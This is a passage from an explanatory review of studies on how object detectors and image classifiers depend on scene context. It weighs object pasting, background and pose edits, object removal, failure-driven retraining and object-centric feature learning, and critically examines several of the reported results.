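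The table is also relevant to the dispute over random placement. X-Paste lowered Co-DINO's ordinary AP by 0.9 points but cut its STRANGE-Bench gap by almost three quarters, so measuring only ordinary AP would have made X-Paste look harmful.

However, the gap can also shrink because detection gets worse. Mosaic, an augmentation that joins several photographs into a grid, gave Co-DINO the smallest COCO gap of all, 6.4 points, but AP fell from 53.2 to 46.1 for objects in typical combinations and from 44.0 to 39.7 for objects in atypical ones.

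### Why generated scenes improve so much more

The reductions of 1.6 and 23.0 points differ partly because the classifier's gap on COCO was only 5.5 points to begin with. It could not have fallen by 23 points unless the model became much better at recognizing objects alongside atypical objects than alongside typical ones. But the reduction on COCO was also smaller as a share of the original gap, at only 29%, while on STRANGE-Bench the gap disappeared.

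STRANGE-Bench also resembles the pasted training images, since both show collections of unrelated objects, mostly in full view. X-Paste and AAS have a further advantage because they train on generated objects or scenes, and STRANGE-Bench is also generated. But Simple Copy-Paste uses only real cut-outs yet reduced the classifier's gap by 17.9 points, so learning the look of generated pictures can't explain most of the gain.

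Gairola and colleagues also tested whether AAS helps only with classes in its generated training scenes. On the part of STRANGE-Bench that contains only other classes, Co-DINO's gap fell from 7.3 with standard training to 0.9 with X-Paste and AAS. In a separate test, they generated some scenes with another version of the same image generator, and AAS still gave a smaller gap than pasting alone.

The COCO gap may also be harder to close because context causes only part of it. The comparison of real photographs didn't control for object size or occlusion. If the objects in unusual combinations are smaller or more occluded, pasting can't remove that difference.

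The measured benefit also varies with the photographs and the scores used to sort them. When the team sorted the same COCO validation photographs with NPMI scores from Objects365, Simple Copy-Paste with AAS reduced Co-DINO's gap from 8.1 to 6.3, a much larger drop than the one from 9.2 to 8.5 in the main test. On photographs from Objects365, the gap fell only from 4.6 to 4.3. The results on generated scenes are strong evidence that training data causes much of the failure there, but on real photographs most of the gap remained after every kind of pasting that did not reduce ordinary accuracy.

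### Retraining on moved objects and new backgrounds

Zlotnikov and colleagues tested whether ContextShift's edits make useful training data. They retrained YOLO26M for 40 epochs on COCO's 118,000 training photographs, either alone or with about 11,000 edited ones. Each retraining run with edited photographs used only one kind of edit, such as a replaced background or a rotated object. They tested the resulting detectors on 990 photographs that were not the source of any training images.

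Replacing backgrounds and shrinking, enlarging, rotating or moving objects during training all improved detection on unedited test photographs. AP rose from 87.7 by between 1.1 and 2.6 points, and misses fell by between 8.9% and 21.1%. In all nine versions, AP (as a fraction) and the number of misses per photograph add up to exactly 1, so the two figures appear to be the same result expressed in different ways. Trained on COCO alone, the detector missed about 122 objects, compared with between 96 and 111 when trained with the edits. The smallest of these improvements could easily be chance.

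It's also unclear whether the edits worked by separating objects from their context. Backgrounds of plain noise gave the best result on unedited photographs, with 22.0% fewer misses, and enlarging objects also helped, so perhaps any extra variety would help. Zlotnikov and colleagues argue that more data can't be the reason, because earlier studies found that repeating training images does harm. Adding 11,000 unedited copies would have tested this directly. They also report 22% to 36% more predictions per photograph but don't say how many of the extra ones were correct.

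The edited test images give better evidence about context. The table shows AP on them as a share of AP on unedited photographs.

| Added training images | Test: new backgrounds | Test: shrunken objects | Test: rotated objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.346 | 0.815 | 0.594 |
| New backgrounds | 0.385 | 0.849 | 0.635 |
| Shrunken objects | 0.356 | 0.935 | 0.619 |
| Rotated objects | 0.348 | 0.831 | 0.823 |

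Each kind of training helped most with the same kind of test. Rotation improved enormously, which makes sense if the detector had simply seen too few objects on their side. New backgrounds, the edit most relevant to context, improved much less. Even after training on them, the detector kept under 40% of its AP. (The released YOLO26M kept 93% in ContextShift's main background test, so this test must differ in some way that the paper doesn't explain.)

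In experiments by Zlotnikov and colleagues, training on new backgrounds raised the average on four tests of other edits by less than 1 point, from about 0.87 to about 0.88. They report a gain of 11.3 points over the baseline and conclude that this training also transfers best to other edits, but they include the difficult background test in the baseline's average and not in the retrained model's.

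### Training on removals and on failures

Training on photographs with objects removed has given similar results. When Shetty and colleagues retrained their image classifier this way, its strict violation rate fell from 34% to 25%, so its scores followed the objects themselves more often. But the test used the same kind of edit as the training. Their retrained segmentation model improved only modestly on photographs of real streets without cars.

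Gairola and colleagues tried removing objects instead of pasting them in. They took the 35,858 COCO training photographs with exactly two labelled classes, erased one class with an inpainting network and trained a DINOv3 classifier to identify the remaining one. The STRANGE-Bench gap narrowed only from 20.0 to 18.2 points, while the COCO gap widened from 4.8 to 5.2 and ordinary accuracy fell slightly.

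They explain this by the range of other objects that the classifier sees alongside each object. Removal often leaves a toaster alone in the image, but only pasting can make a new combination familiar, such as a toaster beside a giraffe. This explanation fits their results and need not contradict those of Shetty and colleagues, who test what happens when an object that usually appears nearby is missing. A detector for half-empty rooms might benefit more from training with removal, and a detector for cluttered rooms from training with pasting.

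Wang and Su retrained a detector on the images in which MetaOD had found failures. Its mAP was 10.5 with these images, 9.3 without insertions and 8.6 with insertions not selected for failure. Taken at face value, these scores mean that pasted objects help only when they cause the detector to make mistakes. But the test had just 100 images, and all three scores are very low, so differences of 1 or 2 points are weak evidence. mAP also doesn't show whether the retrained detector depended less on context.

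### Classifying each object alone

A more drastic remedy is to change the detector's design instead of its training data. A segmentation program would first outline every object, the system would blank out everything else, and a classifier would name each object from its own pixels. A nearby microwave could then no longer affect the label of a toaster. The image-cropping network in Kayhan and van Gemert's clothing test behaved this way.

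However, cropping doesn't stop the first step, segmentation, from depending on context. Segmentation models use context too, as the roads without cars showed, and if the model misses an elephant in a living room, the classifier never receives it. Blanking out the background also creates pictures unlike ordinary photographs, so the classifier would need training on such pictures.

Training can instead teach a network to leave the surroundings out of an object's features. *Mask-supervised Object-centric Representation Learning with LeJEPA* (2026) uses masks to learn one set of features per object. A common way to train such features is to show the network two differently cropped and coloured versions of a photograph and reward it for producing the same features for an object in both. If the object is a toaster in a kitchen, its features can still include the kitchen, because the kitchen is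 in both versions. The new method therefore cuts the toaster out, flips, rescales and rotates it, and pastes it into another photograph. The two pictures then share only the toaster, so any trace of the kitchen makes the toaster's features differ between them. The method learns features rather than bounding boxes, so a detector built on it would still need testing in unusual scenes.

Any detector that ignores the surroundings will do worse on small and blurred objects, which even people often can't name without context. A segment-first detector would therefore probably do well on the elephant but badly on the cup at the back of the shelf.

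One compromise is to classify each object on its own and use the scene only when the result is uncertain. CRTNet, built by Bomatter and colleagues, works roughly this way but still did badly on unsuitable backgrounds, perhaps because its confidence estimates were unreliable there. Training those estimates on examples of objects in unusual places might help, and pasting objects into other scenes could provide them.
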